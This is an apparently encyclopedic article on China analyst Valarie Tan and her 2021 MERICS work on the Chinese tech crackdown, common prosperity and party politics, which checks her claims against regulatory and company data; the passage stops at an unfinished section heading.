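# Valarie Tan: her career and her analysis of Chinese technology regulation and party politics

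## From television correspondent to China analyst in Berlin

Valarie Tan was a television correspondent in Beijing and Shanghai for Channel NewsAsia, a news broadcaster based in Singapore. She then became an analyst of Chinese politics at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin.

All of her identified work for the institute dates from 2021. Most of it concerns the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and its leader, Xi Jinping. Some of it concerns two policies that Xi was pushing hard that year. The first was a series of investigations, fines and new rules for China's internet companies, which began in late 2020 and which outsiders soon called the technology crackdown. The second was "common prosperity", which aimed to narrow the gap between rich and poor, partly by pressing companies and wealthy people to give more.

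### Career

The best published account of Tan's career is the short introduction to an interview in the Indian news magazine The Week, *Xi Jinping is targeting corporate China. Will it work?* (23 December 2021). It lists two Channel NewsAsia postings and her job at MERICS, without dates. No reliable public source gives her education, the dates of either posting or what she did after MERICS.

Tan had joined MERICS by 3 June 2021, when it published a comment by her, and she was still speaking as a MERICS analyst in the December 2021 interview. By May 2024 her MERICS staff page, *Valarie Tan*, described her as a "Former Analyst", as it still did in August 2026. She therefore left between that interview and May 2024.

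Tan's job as an analyst was a research post, and apparently not a senior one. In the German edition of a November 2021 newsletter, MERICS (2021) gave her title as "Wissenschaftliche Mitarbeiterin", the usual German term for a member of research staff. The English edition listed her colleagues Katja Drinhausen and Jacob Gunter as senior analysts.

The Week described her research focus as Chinese elites and global entrepreneurs, debates in society and the media, and political communication. That description doesn't mention technology regulation, which was only one part of her work. The magazine's interview with her roughly reflects that balance. Two of the seven questions were about industries under regulatory pressure, one on internet companies and the other on cosmetic surgery and semiconductors. The other five were about factions in the party, Xi's anti-corruption campaign, the intellectuals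 known as the New Left, the coming party congress and Xi's use of Mao Zedong's ideas.

MERICS classified her work similarly. It sorts its research into nine fields, including "Industrial Policy and Technology" and "Digital China", but lists the three comments she wrote alone under "Party and State". She co-wrote her one identified article about technology regulation with fellow analyst Kai von Carnap. It is safer to describe her as an analyst of the party whose work extended to its technology policies than as a specialist in technology law.

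### The institute

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, founded MERICS in 2013. The institute is a charitable limited company. It publishes in English and German on China's politics, economy and society. The Week called it Europe's leading think tank on the country.

Organisations can become members of MERICS. On pages such as *The CCP at 100*, a collection for the party's centenary, the institute offers them help with their "most critical strategic decisions concerning China". It also offers journalists and event organisers staff who can comment, speak on panels and write opinion pieces, much of which would have been familiar to a former correspondent.

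MERICS publishes everything from book-length reports to fifteen-minute podcasts. Tan's identified work there is all short, consisting of comments of a few pages, one podcast and a quotation in a newsletter. The newsletter, *MERICS China Essentials*, shows what the institute wanted from its analysts. A typical item gives the facts of a recent event, what to watch for next and a closing judgement, often in the words of a named member of staff. The format suits readers who have to make a decision that week, but it leaves little room for evidence. So does the format of the comments, in which Tan and von Carnap give many of their figures without a source.

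### The sanctions of March 2021

In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on MERICS, an institute that publishes research, and on several other organisations. It was retaliating against the European Union, which had sanctioned four Chinese officials over their alleged role in human rights abuses in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China.

Beijing's stated reason, as quoted in The Week, was that these entities "severely harm China's sovereignty and interests and maliciously spread lies and disinformation". The quoted passage includes no specific study or error, so the charge is hard to test. MERICS rejected it and said it would go on presenting "fact-based analysis" and keep to its mission, "to foster a better and more differentiated understanding of China".

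Three months later, MERICS covered the episode in *Papers on China No 10* (2021), its long report on the party at 100. The report compares the sanctions that China had exchanged with the EU, Britain, Canada and the United States, under a heading about China's attempts to control the narrative internationally. A few pages earlier, it describes Xi's concept of "comprehensive national security", which covers 16 policy fields and centres on the survival of the political system. A definition that wide may leave room for treating foreign research as a security matter.

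It is unclear whether the sanctions on MERICS were still in force in 2026.

Tan sometimes spoke well of Chinese policy, although all her identified work appeared after Beijing sanctioned her institute. She told The Week that the measures against anti-competitive behaviour were overdue and necessary, and in her otherwise severe June comment she praised China's progress on women's education and entrepreneurship. This does not prove her judgements right, but it counts against dismissing them as a sanctioned institute's response to Beijing.

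### The party she wrote about

The CCP turned 100 in 2021 and has governed China since 1949. Some publications, including The Week, call it the Communist Party of China, or CPC. It faces no competitive national elections, so the contests that matter for China's leadership take place inside the party.

The party's upper ranks form a pyramid. A party congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee, a body of several hundred senior figures. The Politburo, which had 25 members in 2021, ranks above the Central Committee. The Politburo Standing Committee, which has had seven members since 2012, is at the top. The general secretary leads the whole party. Xi has held that post since 2012 and is also president of China, but his power comes from the party post.

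Between party congresses, the Central Committee meets in full sessions called plenums. The most important one for Tan's work is the sixth plenum of the 19th Central Committee, held in November 2021. It was the last major meeting before the autumn 2022 congress, which was due to reshuffle the leadership.

The party and the government are formally separate but run side by side. A province has a governor, who heads its government, and a party secretary, who outranks the governor. National regulators work under the same arrangement. They issue rules and fines in the name of the state, and the party leadership sets their direction. An analyst of party politics could therefore help explain fines for an online retailer.

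Plenums take place behind closed doors, and outsiders learn the results from communiqués, the party newspaper *People's Daily* and the state news agency Xinhua. Analysts therefore look closely at the wording, noting which slogans are new, which have gone and whose names appear together. Much of what The Week called political communication is work of this kind. In her comments Tan often printed the party's phrases in Chinese characters next to her English translation, so that anyone who reads Chinese can check her version. An official phrase is good evidence of what the leadership wants people to repeat, but much weaker evidence of what its members argued about in private.

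### Publications and interviews

Seven pieces by Tan, or with her as a named contributor, can be identified with fair confidence. All are from 2021.

- On 3 June MERICS published Tan's *Women hold up half the sky, but men rule the party*, a comment on the near absence of women from the party's leadership. It formed part of the institute's centenary collection.
- In about the autumn came von Carnap and Tan's *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes*, a MERICS comment on the new rules for internet companies. It has no date, but its authors look back over the 12 months since October 2020.
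- In November, while the sixth plenum was still sitting, MERICS published Tan's *Xi Jinping cements his power with resolution on history*. A resolution on history is an official party judgement on its own past; the party had passed only two before, in 1945 and 1981. Tan was writing before the wording of the third was public.
- Later that week she supplied the analysis for the lead item of the institute's newsletter, MERICS's *6th plenum + COP26 + Singles' Day*. By then the plenum had passed the resolution and issued its communiqué.
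- State media released the full text on 16 November, and Tan gave a first reading of it in a 14-minute podcast, MERICS's *Xi Jinping's Resolution on History, with Valarie Tan*.
- In December a revised version of the technology comment appeared in an online magazine on Asian affairs, as The Diplomat's *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes* (2021). Long passages are the same, word for word, as in von Carnap and Tan's original. The revision has more on Xi's long-term goals and on foreign companies leaving China.
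- On 23 December The Week published its interview with her, the widest-ranging of the seven and the only one in which she answers an outside journalist's questions at length.

Tan wrote at least one more comment. The institute's page about party and state lists three under her name alone, including the June comment on women and the November comment on the resolution. The third appears next to the June comment, among pieces from the spring and early summer of 2021, and probably dates from the same months. Its title and subject are unknown.

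## How China's technology rules fit together

In *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes*, probably from about October 2021, von Carnap and Tan looked for order in a year of fines and new rules that many companies found chaotic. They concluded that the campaign was consolidating the state's power and gradually implementing a broad legal framework. That conclusion has held up better than some of their supporting details.

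### The argument

Von Carnap and Tan begin with a speech that Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce group Alibaba, gave on 24 October 2020. Ma told an audience from China's financial elite that their incompetence had left the country with a badly underdeveloped financial system, and hinted that his own financial technology business might fix it. Von Carnap and Tan treat the speech as the moment Beijing moved "from toleration to confrontation" in its dealings with the big internet companies. They add that 14 ministries and agencies launched Operation Cyber Sword (网剑行动), a campaign to rein in the sector, on the same day. Over the next year regulators fined hundreds of companies and removed apps from stores. Ma, until then the richest man in China, was not seen in public for three months.

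Companies found it hard to guess which industry would be next, and von Carnap and Tan accepted that the campaign seemed to lack a system. They attributed this to regulators trying out new legal powers in one industry after another. Most of the important laws had come into effect within the previous two years, they wrote, and the agencies were under pressure to use and test them. Meanwhile, the ministries behind the rules were "coming together under one flag".

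The authors focus mostly on two agencies. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition and consumer protection rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and algorithms. According to the authors, SAMR handled more than 3,000 unfair-competition cases and imposed CNY 206 million in fines in the first half of 2021. They also wrote that CAC had found more than 100 apps breaking personal data rules and had ordered Didi, the country's biggest ride-hailing app, offline. Such an order can hurt a company that depends on its app more than a fine would.

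The 100 apps were probably the 105 that CAC cited on 21 May 2021. According to Caixin's *Douyin, Kuaishou Cited for Illegally Collecting Personal Data* (2021), the list included the country's leading short-video apps and LinkedIn. CAC gave the operators 15 business days to report their fixes.

### A campaign that came round every year

Von Carnap and Tan correctly gave the date of Cyber Sword and the number of agencies. Mo (2020), in *Campaign to tackle internet market problems*, reported that SAMR and 13 other ministries published the notice on the Saturday (24 October). But 14 ministries can't have agreed on a joint notice in response to a speech given the same day. Von Carnap and Tan write only that Ma was "perhaps unaware" of the launch, which stops short of claiming that his speech prompted it.

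The 2020 campaign also had predecessors. Asia IP's *2015 Red Shield Net Sword Draws to a Close* (2015) described an annual sweep against fake goods online, run by the State Administration for Industry and Commerce (SAIC). Its Chinese name contains 网剑, the two characters that MERICS translated as "Cyber Sword". In 2017, SAIC and nine other agencies held a campaign from May to November. The official plan, SAIC's *2017 网络市场监管专项行动方案* (2017), has the same formal title as the 2020 version. Food Compliance International's *2019 Special Action Plan on Supervision of Online Market* (2019) records another round, involving eight ministries, from June to November.

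More agencies backed the 2020 round, but it was due to end that December, and most of the events in the comment happened after it was over. The comment therefore uses "Cyber Sword" as a loose name for the wider crackdown when it describes China as wielding the sword against entire industries.

Its aims were mostly ordinary. Wang (2020), in *Effort targets crimes related to e-commerce*, presented it as consumer protection for the year-end shopping season. The north-western province of Shaanxi issued its own version, the Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation's *陕西省 2020网络市场监管专项行动（网剑行动）方案* (2020), with seven tasks covering, among other things, fake medicines, overpriced masks, the wildlife trade, false advertising and sales by livestream. It also told officials to act against platforms that imposed unreasonable restrictions on the merchants who sold through them, which points towards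 the later crackdown. SAMR later fined Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan for one such restriction, which forced merchants to choose one platform over its rivals.

Von Carnap and Tan mention six tasks but list only five, one of which is "centralizing control of online sales". The closest match in Shaanxi's plan is 集中治理网上销售侵权假冒伪劣商品, a concentrated clean-up of counterfeit and shoddy goods sold online. If the national notice used similar wording, von Carnap and Tan seem to have translated only the first half of the phrase. This small error would make a campaign against counterfeits look like a centralisation of control, which happens to favour their thesis.

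### Old laws in new use

The comment describes the Anti-Unfair Competition Law as "in effect since 2019", but that was only the year of its latest amendment. Legislators adopted the law in 1993, revised it in 2017 and amended it in 2019, according to the National People's Congress' *Anti-Unfair Competition Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019). *Law of the People's Republic of China Against Unfair Competition* (1993), an entry in the World Intellectual Property Organization's legal database, gives 1 December 1993 as the date the original took effect.

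The Anti-Monopoly Law, the basis for the largest fines, is also older than the authors suggest. It came into force in 2008, according to *Antitrust in China* by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The table lists the five laws that the authors connect with enforcement up to that point, with the authors' dates for the last three.

| Law | First in force | Main enforcer in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Unfair Competition Law | 1993 | SAMR |
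| Anti-Monopoly Law | 2008 | SAMR |
| Cyber Security Law | 2017 | CAC |
| E-Commerce Law | 2019 | SAMR |
| Data Security Law | 2021 | CAC |

Only two of the five date from 2019 or later. A sixth, the Personal Information Protection Law, was new in 2021, but the authors wrote that it had not yet played a big role.

Their broader point still holds in a different form, because regulators had hardly used some of the older powers online. The Asia Society noted that the 2017 revision had extended the Anti-Unfair Competition Law to software and networks. Article 12, for instance, forbids a company to trick users into uninstalling a rival's product. Yet Qu reported in August 2021, in *China’s antitrust watchdog deputises new sheriffs to rein in Wild West*, that SAMR had largely refrained from applying the law to online commerce. In the southern province of Guangdong, only three of the 351 unfair-competition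 cases that officials investigated in 2020 involved the internet.

If the powers had been available for years, their novelty can't explain why agencies began to use them in earnest at the end of 2020. Orders from the party leadership explain it better. SAMR's antitrust report for 2020, *中国反垄断年度执法报告（2020）* (2021), gives the sequence. On 30 November Xi Jinping told the Politburo to speed up work on competition law. On 11 December the Politburo called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital". Five days later the party's annual economic conference made this one of eight priorities for 2021. SAMR opened its case against Alibaba on 24 December. Von Carnap and Tan were right that somebody was pushing the enforcers, and this chronology is stronger evidence for it than the age of the laws.

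### Why the two totals for fines differ

The comment gives two totals for fines, over USD 3 billion for the year and CNY 206 million (about USD 32 million) for the first half of 2021, but doesn't explain the gap between them. The first is nearly a hundred times the second because the fines were issued under different laws.

Most of the larger sum must have come from antitrust cases. The next year's SAMR report, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, puts all antitrust penalties in 2021 at CNY 23.59 billion. Alibaba paid CNY 18.23 billion and Meituan CNY 3.44 billion, together 92% of the total. SAMR set each fine as a share of the company's annual sales in China, 4% for Alibaba and 3% for Meituan, so larger companies faced larger fines. The paper's phrase "hundreds of companies" obscures how concentrated the payments were.

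The figure also fits an October date for the comment. Alibaba's fine was about USD 2.8 billion, and Meituan's, on 8 October 2021, brought the total for the two companies to about USD 3.3 billion. Other penalties might have made up the difference before then, so this is only supporting evidence.

The smaller total comes from cases under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, where most penalties have fixed limits. The maximum is CNY 2 million for false publicity and CNY 3 million for interfering with another company's online service. It would take more than 6,000 fines at the higher limit to equal SAMR's fine on Alibaba. Global Times' *Douyin, Taobao, JD.com picked up by regulator for illicit activity* (2021) gives the number of cases as 3,128, which works out at about CNY 66,000 (some USD 10,000) each, far below the limits. It also attributes the cases to market regulators at every level nationwide,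 while the comment mentions only SAMR. Zhang, in the *South China Morning Post*, described the offences as fake reviews and inflated sales numbers.

Official figures for online cases show the same contrast. China Daily's *Panel 2 Cases of Unfair Competition and Monopoly Involving Online Platforms* (2023) lists CNY 21.67 billion from two antitrust cases and CNY 119 million from 1,998 cases of unfair competition online in 2021.

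The number of cases is a poor guide to how fast enforcement was growing. CGTN (2021), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported 1,345 unfair-competition cases for January to May. If that count and the half-year total cover the same thing, regulators dealt with more cases in June than in the previous five months combined. It seems at least as likely that officials counted the two differently. The jump in antitrust penalties is clearer. The total for 2021 was about 52 times that for 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba, Meituan paid the bulk of China’s US$3 billion antitrust fines*.

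### One flag or several

There is good evidence that the agencies were working more closely together. SAMR, the product of a merger, took over the antitrust duties of three separate bodies in 2018 (Gibson Dunn, 2019). In 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, added CAC, the public security ministry, the party's propaganda department and the Supreme People's Court to its anti-monopoly committee.

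The rules on app data are an example of this cooperation. In March 2021 CAC, SAMR and the industry and public security ministries jointly defined what personal information 39 common types of app could require. According to the law firm Garrigues, CAC found on 1 May that an app from iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company, was collecting data it did not need. The company missed the deadline for correcting this, and the app disappeared from the major stores. One agency thus enforced a standard that four had set together, much as one would expect from von Carnap and Tan's argument.

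Some of this coordination began before the crackdown and had little formal power. The State Council's *国务院办公厅关于同意建立网络市场监管部际联席会议制度的函* (2016) approved a joint conference of ten agencies on online markets, the body behind the later Cyber Sword notice. The conference was to hold one or two regular meetings a year. It had no official seal and could not issue formal documents of its own.

A rival reading is that the agencies were acting separately, or even competing for territory. Their work certainly overlapped. On 26 July 2021 the industry ministry announced its own six-month campaign against poor data security and practices such as blocking links to other companies' services, according to the State Council's website. In August SAMR published draft rules that also covered link-blocking. Von Carnap and Tan describe data security and personal information as CAC's field, but SAMR had run its own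 six-month action on personal information. DigiChina's *Translation* includes the orders from that action.

The overlap shows that several agencies could still give orders to the same company under the paper's "one flag." It does not prove rivalry, because ministries that share a goal can still have overlapping duties, and these announcements record no dispute between them.

Local regulators were also gaining power. SAMR's August draft would have let its provincial and municipal bureaus investigate unfair competition online. In 2021 provincial authorities already handled eight of the 11 cases in which regulators penalised a company for abusing a dominant market position, although SAMR handled the Alibaba and Meituan cases itself. "Consolidation" is therefore a more accurate description of policymaking than of enforcement.

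The most detailed support for the rival reading comes from Sheehan (2024), *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study of artificial intelligence rules for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Sheehan worked backwards from the final text of two regulations to the people and events that shaped them. He concluded that the rules came from mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers, through public argument and "bureaucratic wrangling", rather than by edict from party leaders. Xi set the general direction and was the final backstop, but did not appear to be writing the rules.

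Sheehan's evidence doesn't apply easily to antitrust, where the Politburo issued instructions less than two weeks before the Alibaba case. But it is evidence against treating every new technology rule as part of a single plan. The record best supports a weaker version of von Carnap and Tan's claim, that the leadership made control of the internet industry a priority and agencies with overlapping powers then pursued it through projects they had often already begun.

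### From algorithms to generative AI

Von Carnap and Tan expected more changes, and singled out a planned three-year clean-up of algorithms. On 27 August 2021, CAC had published draft rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, products or videos each user of an app sees. CAC issued the draft alone, but SAMR and the industry and public security ministries joined it in issuing the final version, which was signed on 31 December and took effect on 1 March 2022.

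The rules require companies to promote content that fits "mainstream value orientations" and to intervene manually when lists of popular topics do not fit them. Users can switch recommendations off. Businesses may not use algorithms to compete unfairly or to charge customers unreasonably different prices, and they must protect pay and rest time for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

The competition provisions are the most relevant to the "one flag" claim. Qu reported that SAMR's own August draft would have stopped platforms from using data and algorithms to raise traffic or influence users' choices. Two agencies were therefore drafting rules on algorithms in the same month, and four months later both signed the same regulation.

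Sheehan traces China's regulation of algorithms to the party's alarm over Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of an editor to choose which stories people read. Regulators were already taking stopgap measures between 2017 and 2020. The protection for workers came from a 2020 magazine article about the dangers delivery riders faced when algorithms set their routes and times. Jack Ma's speech on 24 October 2020 was therefore not much of a turning point in this part of technology policy.

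The 2022 rules also created an algorithm registry. Companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion or have "social mobilization capabilities" must give the authorities basic information about those algorithms and assess their security. CAC's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound or video that AI generates or alters, took effect on 10 January 2023. They required digital watermarks on such content and extended registration to organisations that supply the technology to other companies. Rules on generative AI followed later that year, and Sheehan counts the registry among the cornerstones of the regulatory system that includes them.

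This sequence is good evidence for the "progressive implementation of a broad legal framework" that the authors described before any of these rules took effect. It is weaker evidence that the agencies were uniting. CAC drafted all three sets of rules, and SAMR did not sign the one on deep synthesis, so much of the new power went to a single regulator. In early 2024 the framework was still a collection of rules for particular uses, and China was debating whether to write a general AI law.

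More than five years after Ma's speech, SAMR still presented its competition work as permanent. In December 2025 it promised to continue "routine supervision" of the major platforms, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Antitrust Oversight of Online Platforms* (2025). The most punishing phase had passed by then, but the regulator and its powers remained, as von Carnap and Tan's reading would suggest.

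## Who gains and who loses from the technology rules

In December 2021 The Week asked Tan whether the technology crackdown would help Xi Jinping redistribute income. She doubted it. She welcomed many of the rules but expected them to cut the companies' revenue and therefore their hiring. She said of the large donations companies were making, "I'm not sure [if] it is really reaching the people who need it."

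### Common prosperity

Xi set out his policy of common prosperity on 17 August 2021, in a speech to the party's main economic commission. The speech was published in English as *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (2022). He ruled out both "prosperity for a minority" and "rigid egalitarianism", and wanted an income distribution shaped like an olive, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Without giving figures, he said income gaps should narrow gradually by 2025 and reach "an appropriate range" by the middle of the century.

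The policy relies on three kinds of distribution. Primary distribution is what people earn in the market. Secondary distribution is what the state redistributes through taxes, social insurance and transfer payments, and tertiary distribution is mainly charity. Xi was wary of generous welfare, which he thought bred idleness. In a passage on regulating high incomes, he called for tax incentives for rich people and companies to "give more back to society", and for tighter anti-monopoly oversight.

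Competition policy was therefore officially part of common prosperity, although the crackdown had begun most of a year earlier. Andrew Collier, who wrote a book on the campaign, describes how action against internet platforms grew into a wider economic and cultural programme that was "short on details".

### Alibaba and its merchants

Tan's main example was Alibaba. SAMR, the market regulator, had fined the company for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Tan said that once the exclusive contracts ended, merchants could reach more customers elsewhere and no longer had to pay Alibaba's sometimes exorbitant fees. Alibaba would lose a steady source of income.

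SAMR's findings support the first part of this. In 2019 Alibaba's platforms handled 61.83% of the value of goods sold online in China and took 71.17% of the service revenue of the ten main platforms, according to the translated extracts in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*. Few merchants could afford to leave. According to SAMR's decision, Alibaba enforced exclusivity by keeping a "grey list" of merchants who had opened a shop or joined a sale on a rival platform, and shutting them out of its big sales until they complied. It also pushed some down the search results. TechNode (2021) reports that the appliance maker Galanz complained in 2019 that its products had disappeared from searches on Alibaba's Tmall after it refused to leave a rival, Pinduoduo.

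The pressure fell mainly on big sellers. Alibaba sorted its merchants into seven grades and banned "key" merchants in the top three from opening shops elsewhere. The ruling therefore most directly freed established brands, which were not the group common prosperity was meant to help. Smaller merchants might gain later if the platforms lowered their fees to compete for them.

Tan's point about fees needs correcting, because SAMR banned Alibaba's exclusivity requirement but not its fees. SAMR found that Alibaba set commissions and marketing charges in standard contracts that merchants had little power to negotiate. In a separate guidance letter, it told Alibaba not to charge unfairly high fees. Merchants who stayed on the platform still had to pay, and any saving depended on how well they could bargain once they were free to sell elsewhere.

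Alibaba's fine of CNY 18.2 billion comes to about CNY 13 for each of China's 1.4 billion people. The company's executives had an obvious reason to reassure investors. They said neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity would materially affect its e-commerce business, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*.

Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025), in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, found a much larger cost. They combined data from similar companies to model how Alibaba would have done without the case, and estimated that the case cut its gross profit margins by 7% to 9%. Over the longest period they measured, the fine was only 1.8% of the market value Alibaba lost, which implies a loss of around USD 150 billion. Yet once SAMR announced the penalty, the shares rose by up to 9% relative to the market, probably because investors had feared a harsher one.

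Shares in JD.com, a rival that stood to gain merchants, also fell 17% to 20% relative to the market during the investigation. Investors seem to have lowered their valuation of the whole industry, so shareholders in Alibaba's competitors can have gained little from its loss. Beijing was acting against other platforms in the same months, and some of the loss that Khoo and colleagues measured may be due to that wider campaign.

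Alibaba reported that its revenue grew 19% in the year to March 2022, but only 9% in the last quarter of that year. Growth fell to 2% in the same quarter a year later, according to Alibaba's *阿里巴巴集團 2023 年 3 月份季度及 2023 財務年度業績公告* (2023). The end of exclusive contracts may have contributed to the slowdown, but Alibaba's share of online sales had already fallen by 14 percentage points between 2015 and 2019, while those contracts were in force.

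### Advertising and overtime

Tan's second example was a ban on pop-up ads in apps. Users would see fewer misleading ads, but many apps depended on the ad revenue and would have less to spend on staff. "Ban" may be too strong a word, since von Carnap and Tan's earlier comment described only the removal of 80% of misleading ads that led to other companies' web pages. They added that companies were laying off staff in ad sales, gaming and private tutoring. They gave no source for the 80% and no estimate of how much the ads had earned, so the size of the effect is unknown.

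The evidence on overtime is better. Many technology companies had worked a "996" week, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. On 27 August 2021 China's top court and its labour ministry called the practice illegal in model cases meant to guide other courts, as White (2021) reported in the Financial Times. Tan thought this was good for workers' welfare, but pointed out that many workers had valued the extra pay.

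Some employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, lost pay when the company stopped requiring its staff in China to work a sixth day every second week. Their August pay fell by 17%, according to Yang and Goh (2021) of Reuters, or by 20%, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Workers Take a 20% Pay Hit as Sunday Overtime Ends* (2021). Most of the drop came from losing weekend overtime, for which Chinese law entitles employees to double pay. At that rate, just over two extra days a month were worth more than four ordinary days' wages, or roughly a sixth of total pay in a normal month of about 22 working days.

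Employees who actually worked less gave up pay for free time. One product manager told Reuters that the workload hadn't changed, which would mean less pay for the same work. By November, ByteDance had gone further by limiting work to 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. from Monday to Friday, with paid overtime only by permission, according to The China Project's *ByteDance shortens work hours and Kuaishou loses its CEO* (2021).

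ByteDance had changed its schedule before the model cases came out, so the court can't have caused the August pay cut on its own. Workers had been campaigning against 996 for about two years, and officials had begun to support them.

These employees were well paid, so delivery riders are a better test of whether the rules helped poorer workers. The trade-off is harsher for riders because they are paid per order and can lose income when they take a break. The city of Xiamen asked companies to give riders a 20-minute break for every four hours of work. Yang and Goh quote one social media user who worried that riders would simply drive faster.

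### Cosmetic surgery and "unproductive" spending

The Week also asked Tan about new restrictions on advertising for cosmetic surgery. She described apps with millions of downloads that use AI to scan a user's face and recommend procedures. The user then chooses a surgeon from a list ranked by reviews. The companies also make money from the data they collect.

Tan gave two explanations for the restrictions. The first was consumer protection, after reports of false advertising, unlicensed practitioners and botched operations. She said officials also wanted to reduce "appearance anxiety" and had banned online loans for surgery for that reason. Her second explanation was that Beijing regarded this kind of consumption as "not productive", because it benefited a select group and did little for wider development.

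Consumer protection is enough to explain the rules on advertising and loans. The economic explanation is an inference about motives, and Tan cited no official document for it, but it fits what other analysts were saying. Fortune (2021) reported that Beijing wanted "hard tech", such as semiconductors and new materials, more than consumer apps. It quoted Jude Blanchette, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as saying that Xi did not care whether meals arrived 14% faster. Tan contrasted cosmetic surgery with semiconductors, for which China wanted to rely less on Taiwan, the United States and Europe.

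### Can power be consolidated while aims clash?

After discussing the technology examples, Tan said that Beijing's policies showed "a form of mis-alignment and mis-coordination". A few months earlier, she and von Carnap had argued that the campaign was consolidating the state's power and that its agencies were "coming together under one flag". These views are compatible if the first is about the policies' results and the second is about the state's legal authority. SAMR can get better at stopping exclusive contracts while the resulting fall in confidence eliminates jobs that the government wants to keep.

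Xi's August speech contains this tension. He wanted more graduates and skilled workers to reach the middle-income group and wanted to energise entrepreneurs, but he also wanted to restrain capital and large companies, in a sector that Tan called a very good provider of jobs. A single leader was pursuing all these aims, so they could clash without any disagreement between ministries. "Mis-alignment" therefore seems right. "Mis-coordination" is harder to reconcile with "one flag", and Tan gave no example of two agencies working against each other.

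If the leadership considered consumer apps unproductive, as Tan thought, it may instead have knowingly accepted some job losses there to pursue other goals. Two weeks before her interview appeared, Xi was still calling for common prosperity and stricter regulation of capital, in a speech published as *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China’s Development* (2022).

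Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who wrote a book on the crackdown, later took a harsher version of Tan's view. In South China Morning Post's *Beijing’s intervention in Chinese markets, including tech, could strangle ‘economic dynamism’* (2024), she described a shift of control that allowed more state participation in the industry. In Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, she said the campaign had produced few if any benefits, damaged investors' confidence and apparently entrenched the companies that were already dominant. Tan, by contrast, had seen real gains for merchants, users and workers.

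### Jobs and investment after 2021

Tan said that job cuts at technology companies were already above normal in 2021 and would probably continue in 2022. She also expected companies to be less willing to invest.

The first official figures seemed to contradict her. Caixin's *Chinese Internet Companies Add 79,100 Jobs in Nine Months* (2022) reports that the internet regulator, CAC, counted 295,900 hires and 216,800 departures at 12 large companies between July 2021 and mid-March 2022. CAC said 11 of the 12 had hired more people than they lost. But CAC was responding to press reports of mass layoffs, and it had helped run the crackdown. Its total also doesn't rule out heavy cuts in particular departments.

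Later company figures fit her forecast better. The CAC's statement included a prediction from Tencent, the owner of WeChat, that its workforce would keep growing in 2022, but it shrank by 3.8%, to 108,436, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent beats fourth-quarter profit estimates, as president Martin Lau Chi-ping leaves board*. Alibaba's workforce fell by 7.7% in the year to March 2023, from 254,941 to 235,216, according to Stock Analysis' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (HKG:9988)*.

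Alibaba's much steeper decline in staff in 2025 is a poor test of Tan's forecast. Most of it followed the sale of the retailer Sun Art and the department-store chain Intime, according to Freedom Broker's *В 2025 году численность персонала Alibaba сократилась на 34%* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report.

Xinhua's *China's internet sector reports steady growth in 2021* (2022) and *China's internet sector R&D spending sees faster growth in 2022* (2023) contain the industry ministry's growth figures for the whole sector.

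| Change on the previous year | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +21.2% | −1.1% |
| Profit | +13.3% | +3.3% |
| Research and development spending | +5.0% | +7.7% |

Revenue fell for the first time since the data began in 2017. The ministry's published totals imply a bigger drop, of about 6%, and growth of only about 2% in research spending, probably because the ministry changed which companies it counted from one year to the next. Research spending rose on either measure, contrary to Tan's forecast of weaker investment. But research is only one kind of investment, and in 2022 Tencent closed weak businesses and sold some of its stakes in other companies.

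It is much harder to say how much of this the rules caused. South China Morning Post attributed the fall in revenue to Covid-19 controls and a slowing economy as well as regulation. *China's crackdown on tech may snuff out innovative enterprises* (2021), from the Hong Kong economics institute HKUST IEMS, describes a slowdown that began in late 2021 and went well beyond the industries under regulatory pressure. Tan was right that large companies would cut staff, and her explanation is plausible, but these figures are not enough to distinguish it from the others.

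### Donations and the later easing

Quartz reported that technology companies pledged billions of dollars to charity after Xi's August speech. There seems to be no good evidence on whether the money reduced inequality. A pledge doesn't show who received the money, or whether the company would have given it anyway. Even if income gaps narrowed, researchers would have to separate the effect of donations from that of taxes, pensions and wages. Tan's doubt was reasonable, but nobody has shown that the donations failed.

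Beijing softened its treatment of the companies in the years after the interview. SAMR announced on 30 August 2024 (the date given in Asia Economy's *China's 'Alibaba Regulation' Over?*) that Alibaba had stopped forcing merchants into exclusive arrangements. Bloomberg's *Alibaba wins Beijing’s approval in end to years-long scrutiny* interpreted the announcement as a sign of support for the whole internet sector. The timing also had a more routine explanation, since the last of the three yearly compliance reports that SAMR had demanded was due at the end of 2023. Xi gave a clearer signal in February 2025, when he met leading private entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma. A law promoting the private economy took effect that May.

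By 2026 Alibaba was also doing more of the work that Beijing favoured. In a June 2026 filing, it reported that its cloud division's revenue from outside customers had grown by 40% in the latest quarter, that AI products provided 30% of that revenue, and that it was producing its own AI chips at scale. Common prosperity was still official policy. In *Solidly Promoting Common Prosperity for All People*, Gong quotes Xi as placing it in the guiding ideology of the party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

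## Power, ideology and women in the Communist Party

Tan thought Beijing's economic policies were clashing, but she had little doubt about Xi Jinping's control of the party. In a December 2021 interview with The Week, she briefly described how he gained that control. Six months earlier, in a comment for MERICS, she had tried to explain why so few women share power in the party.

### How Xi gained control

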